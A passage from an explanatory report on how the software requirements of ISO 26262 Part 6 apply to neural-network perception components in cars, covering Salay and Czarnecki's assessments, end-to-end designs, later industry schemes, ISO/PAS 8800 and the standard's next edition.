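| Graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions running | + | + | ++ | ++ |
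| Independent parallel redundancy, such as different software in each path | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A developer may replace a listed method with another, but has to give a rationale showing that the replacement satisfies the requirement. Similarly, if structural coverage is too low, the developer either adds tests or explains why more aren't needed.

ISO 26262 is also not a law. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, says that vehicles don't have to comply with it to be approved. Carmakers follow it partly because German law makes them pay for damage if they can't prove that they used state-of-the-art methods. The standard therefore doesn't require a carmaker to agree a replacement for a requirement with a regulator in advance, as Collins Aerospace did with the FAA, but the carmaker may have to defend the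 replacement in court after a crash.

This freedom helps when a method applies only to program code but its purpose applies more widely. For example, one rule forbids using the same variable name for two things, because the confusion can hide bugs. A network has no variable names of that kind, so a developer can drop the rule and look for another way to make the design clear. Salay and colleagues want the standard to call for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques throughout, instead of naming particular ones. They say the present wording also hinders mature alternatives to ordinary programming, such as functional and logic programming.

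The freedom doesn't help when a network can't meet the requirement itself. The rule on variable names belongs to a requirement with eight stated aims, one of which is "readability and comprehensibility". This requirement has a stated purpose, which most DO-178C objectives lack, but a large network still can't meet it.

### Two assessments of Part 6

In 2017, Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262. They set aside the 41 that concern software architecture because they assumed people would still program it. They sorted the other 34, which concern individual units, by whether each applied to machine learning directly, after some adaptation, or not at all. About 40% of the 34 did not apply, regardless of how strongly the standard recommends them. Many highly recommended techniques did apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where safety depends on them least.

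In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed every requirement in Part 6. They counted 83 methods, which differs from the earlier count by eight, the number of coding guidelines. At unit level, they reject all ten design principles and the back-to-back test between model and code, and they call the three coverage measures "not directly applicable". These make up 14 of the 34 unit-level methods, or 41%, which is consistent with the earlier figure.

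They discuss 14 existing requirements that machine learning affects. Their summary sorts them roughly as follows:

| Judgement | Requirements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Generally not applicable | Choice of programming language, coding guidelines, design principles | 3 |
| Not directly applicable, but similar measures could serve the intent | Structural coverage | 1 |
| Partly applicable | Software safety requirements, unit specifications, derivation of test cases | 3 |
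| Applicable, in some cases with changes | Review of safety requirements, error detection, error handling, design notations, unit verification, unit testing, test environment | 7 |

The last row is less encouraging than it looks. It includes unit verification only on the condition that someone finds a way to interpret the model. In both papers, "applicable" means that a developer can carry out the method, whether or not the result is good evidence. The 2017 paper counts boundary value analysis as directly applicable to a network because testers can do it for any program they can run, but a passing test near the boundary may not show anything about how the network will handle the next image.

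### The methods, sorted by result

The next table covers the ISO 26262 methods in the same way that the previous section covered the DO-178C objectives. The assumed system is a frozen perception network and an ordinary inference program that runs it.

| Result | Method | Judgement of Salay and Czarnecki | Reason for the result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be met | Walk-through and inspection of the source code | Possible only if people can interpret the model | Reviewers can read the inference program but not the weights |
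| Met, but gives almost no evidence | Coding guidelines, ban on hidden data flow | Not applicable | The inference program can follow the rules, and none of them concerns the weights |
| Met, but gives almost no evidence | Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Specific to code, though the network's structure may allow something similar | The flow is nearly the same for every image |
| Met, but gives almost no evidence | Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage | Not directly applicable | One input can cover the inference program |
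| Met if reinterpreted | Unit tests from equivalence classes and boundary values | Applicable as far as a partial specification reaches | The classes describe the images, not how the network groups them |
| Met if reinterpreted | Requirements-based unit tests | Applicable as far as a partial specification reaches | The requirement has to allow some failures |
| Unchanged | Back-to-back test between model and code | Not applicable | Testers can compare the trained network with the deployed one |
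| Unchanged | Interface and resource-usage tests | Directly applicable | They concern connections, memory and running time |

A requirement labelled "not applicable" to neural networks may be one they meet easily, as with the ban on hidden data flow. In ordinary code, data flow is hidden when, for example, one function changes a value that another relies on and nothing in the second function shows it. An inference program satisfies the ban because it passes each layer's outputs explicitly to the next. It satisfies the ban even if the network relies on the grass around a sign to detect the sign, which is the sort of unseen dependence the rule should prevent.

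The sorting here differs most from Salay and Czarnecki's on the back-to-back test. In model-based development, engineers run the model and the code produced from it on the same inputs and compare the results. Salay and Czarnecki presumably reject the test because they treat the trained network as the implementation, which leaves nothing to compare it with. But developers can compare the trained network with the version they install, as with the helicopter weight estimator. The test then works as usual, though it checks only whether the installed version matches the trained network.

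ISO 26262 requires unit tests at every ASIL to demonstrate "the specified functionality", and Salay and Czarnecki conclude that each failed test is serious and needs careful assessment. Hardware engineers can accept a very low error rate because nobody can eliminate random faults, whereas programmers can correct every software error they know about. A network will normally fail some tests even after retraining, so Salay and Czarnecki want to derive an acceptable error rate from the safety requirement and its ASIL. But the standard sets no numerical targets for software errors, so they can't get that rate from the ASIL alone.

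They also propose 12 new requirements. Several are practical, such as documenting how the team splits its data and checking that the loss function reflects safety. Others are much harder to meet. One requires an analysis showing that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output. A pedestrian detector couldn't use the average brightness of an image, for instance, however well it correlated with the presence of pedestrians in the data. Another requires an analysis of why each test passed or failed, because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Both depend on the kind of explanation method that failed to reveal unknown shortcuts in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, so a carmaker couldn't meet these two requirements either.

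### One detector, or one network from camera to steering

So far the network has been a single component, and how much of Part 6 still works depends heavily on how large that component is. When a car with a conventional design has to steer around a pedestrian, a network locates the pedestrian, and programmed components plan a path and turn the wheels. In an end-to-end design, one network converts camera images directly into steering commands, as Bojarski and colleagues demonstrated in 2016.

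| Activity | Network that only finds pedestrians | One network from camera to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Writing safety requirements | Detector, planner and controller each have their own | Only the steering as a whole has any |
| Checking data between components | A monitor can reject a pedestrian who jumps 20 metres between two frames | No component reports a pedestrian, so there is nothing to check |
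| Testing how the car plans its path | Testers enter an invented position and work out an acceptable path | Testers need images, and can judge only the steering |
| Measuring coverage of the planning | Coverage shows which of the planner's decisions the tests exercised | One image can cover all the code |
| Limiting the output | A range check on the steering angle | The same check |

With the small detector, the 41 architectural techniques apply as usual and the problems are confined to one unit. Salay and colleagues argue that the end-to-end network no longer has separate units. A researcher might find that one part of the trained network recognises lanes and another part plans, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them. The network's layers are a kind of architecture, but the same layers could carry out many other tasks. In some cases an end-to-end network also needs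 exponentially more training data than a design with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end networks.

Using separate components can also reduce the work of meeting the standard. ISO 26262 requires safety requirements only where a failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. Salay and Czarnecki point out that if the planner avoids every object and needs only the bounding boxes, the developer doesn't have to apply the same rigour to the component that classifies the objects. An end-to-end network has no output that a developer could exempt this way.

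A network that finds pedestrians, predicts their movements and chooses a gap between them has most of the problems of an end-to-end network, even if developers call it a component. Under the standard, developers should restrict the size of components and give each one a coherent purpose, but reviewers can't judge how complex a network's task has become by reading its weights. Even the best division into components leaves the detector as hard to verify as before, and a flawless planner can still steer into a pedestrian whom the detector didn't report.

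### Later analyses and industry practice

Later researchers mostly agree that Part 6 is insufficient but disagree about how to fix it. In *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020) keep the existing development phases. They survey techniques from machine-learning research and assign each one to the V-model phase where it could help meet a requirement. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) consider the existing phases incomplete and add phases for preparing the data, training the model and deploying it.

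Their scheme also tries to connect test methods to an ASIL. Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, describes the steps:

1. Define the inputs and outputs of each new phase.
2. Choose the properties that the outputs should have, such as completeness of the data or robustness of the model.
3. Match each property with test methods from two existing documents, one on testing AI systems and one on AI in road vehicles.
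4. Rate the rigour of each method as R1 or R2, following an approach in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives.
5. Recommend methods for ASIL A and B.

CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) reports that development teams at Volkswagen already use this scheme. CARIAD is Volkswagen's software company and employs two of the scheme's three designers. One Volkswagen developer says the scheme helped the team find gaps in the data it had selected, but CARIAD gives no figures on whether the resulting networks fail less often.

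The same question applies to the link to the ASIL. Experts judged which properties matter and how effective the methods are, and a component reaches a higher ASIL if its developers use more effective methods. The original tables in ISO 26262 work similarly, but they draw on decades of experience with ordinary software. The scheme also stops at ASIL B, so it may well not be enough for a network that controls steering.

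Sources disagree more sharply about fault injection, in which testers introduce faults on purpose and observe the effects. Salay and Czarnecki say that it applies to neural networks, because testers can change weights at random. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* says that it does not "translate cleanly". The two sources are probably referring to different faults. Changing a weight at random is a good way to imitate a memory error in the car's computer and check whether the system tolerates it, but a poor way to imitate a network that never learned to recognise children.

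A related disagreement is about failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which systematically lists what can go wrong and what would follow. Salay and colleagues think the existing rules on failures are adequate because, although faults can arise in new places such as the training set, the resulting failure is always a wrong output, as with most software. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, objects that the standards mention the need for safe machine learning without prescribing specific techniques for the whole process, from data to deployment. The two positions are compatible if an engineer wants to know both the source of a wrong output and its effects.

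Some requirements have gained little from the research since 2018. In its training slides, the certification company exida (2025) still lists tracing requirements to the implementation and analysing code coverage as not directly applicable to AI models. Salay and Czarnecki had hoped that neuron coverage and an adapted MC/DC could fill the gap in code coverage, but they wrote before most of the experiments that found those measures to be weak indicators of test quality.

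### ISO/PAS 8800 and the next edition

One reason for the gap is the scope of ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. If a car fails to detect a child because its computer crashed, that is a malfunction, but if the network ran exactly as trained, an engineer can call the failure a limit of performance, which belongs to another standard, ISO 21448. Salay and Czarnecki found that the drafts of ISO 21448 addressed such limits through hazard analysis and vehicle testing, and set no requirements for software development like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. A flaw learned in training could therefore fall outside the detailed requirements of both standards.

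ISO/PAS 8800, which according to Ansys appeared in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, credits it with beginning to close the gap by introducing an AI-specific safety life cycle and safety properties. It complements ISO 26262 but does not change the tables in Part 6, and according to CARIAD it doesn't define how an AI system should reach an ASIL. A developer who follows it still has to explain, in the argument for ISO 26262, what replaces code inspection or MC/DC. Work on another document, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), began only in June 2026.

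The next edition of ISO 26262 may change Part 6. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) described plans to tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning and to extend an annex on configuration. The Chinese version of the post also mentions guidance on training data. *Automotive Standards Update* (July 2026), from the consultancy Omnex, still listed machine learning validation among the gaps for the committees to address. Part 6 had drawn about 300 comments, more than any other part.

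ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 5 on 14 October 2026, a year earlier than Omnex forecast, and lists the same date for Parts 8 and 10. Part 6 is also in draft. In ISO's summary, its scope runs from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to testing, with no separate phase for data or training, and still excludes nominal performance. Guidance on machine learning could still appear within the existing phases or in an annex, where UL Solutions expected some of it.

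The 2018 edition of Part 6 is still current as of early December 2026, and ISO (2018) reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. The next edition will exempt systems already on sale or in development when it is published, so the networks carmakers are developing now may never have to meet it.
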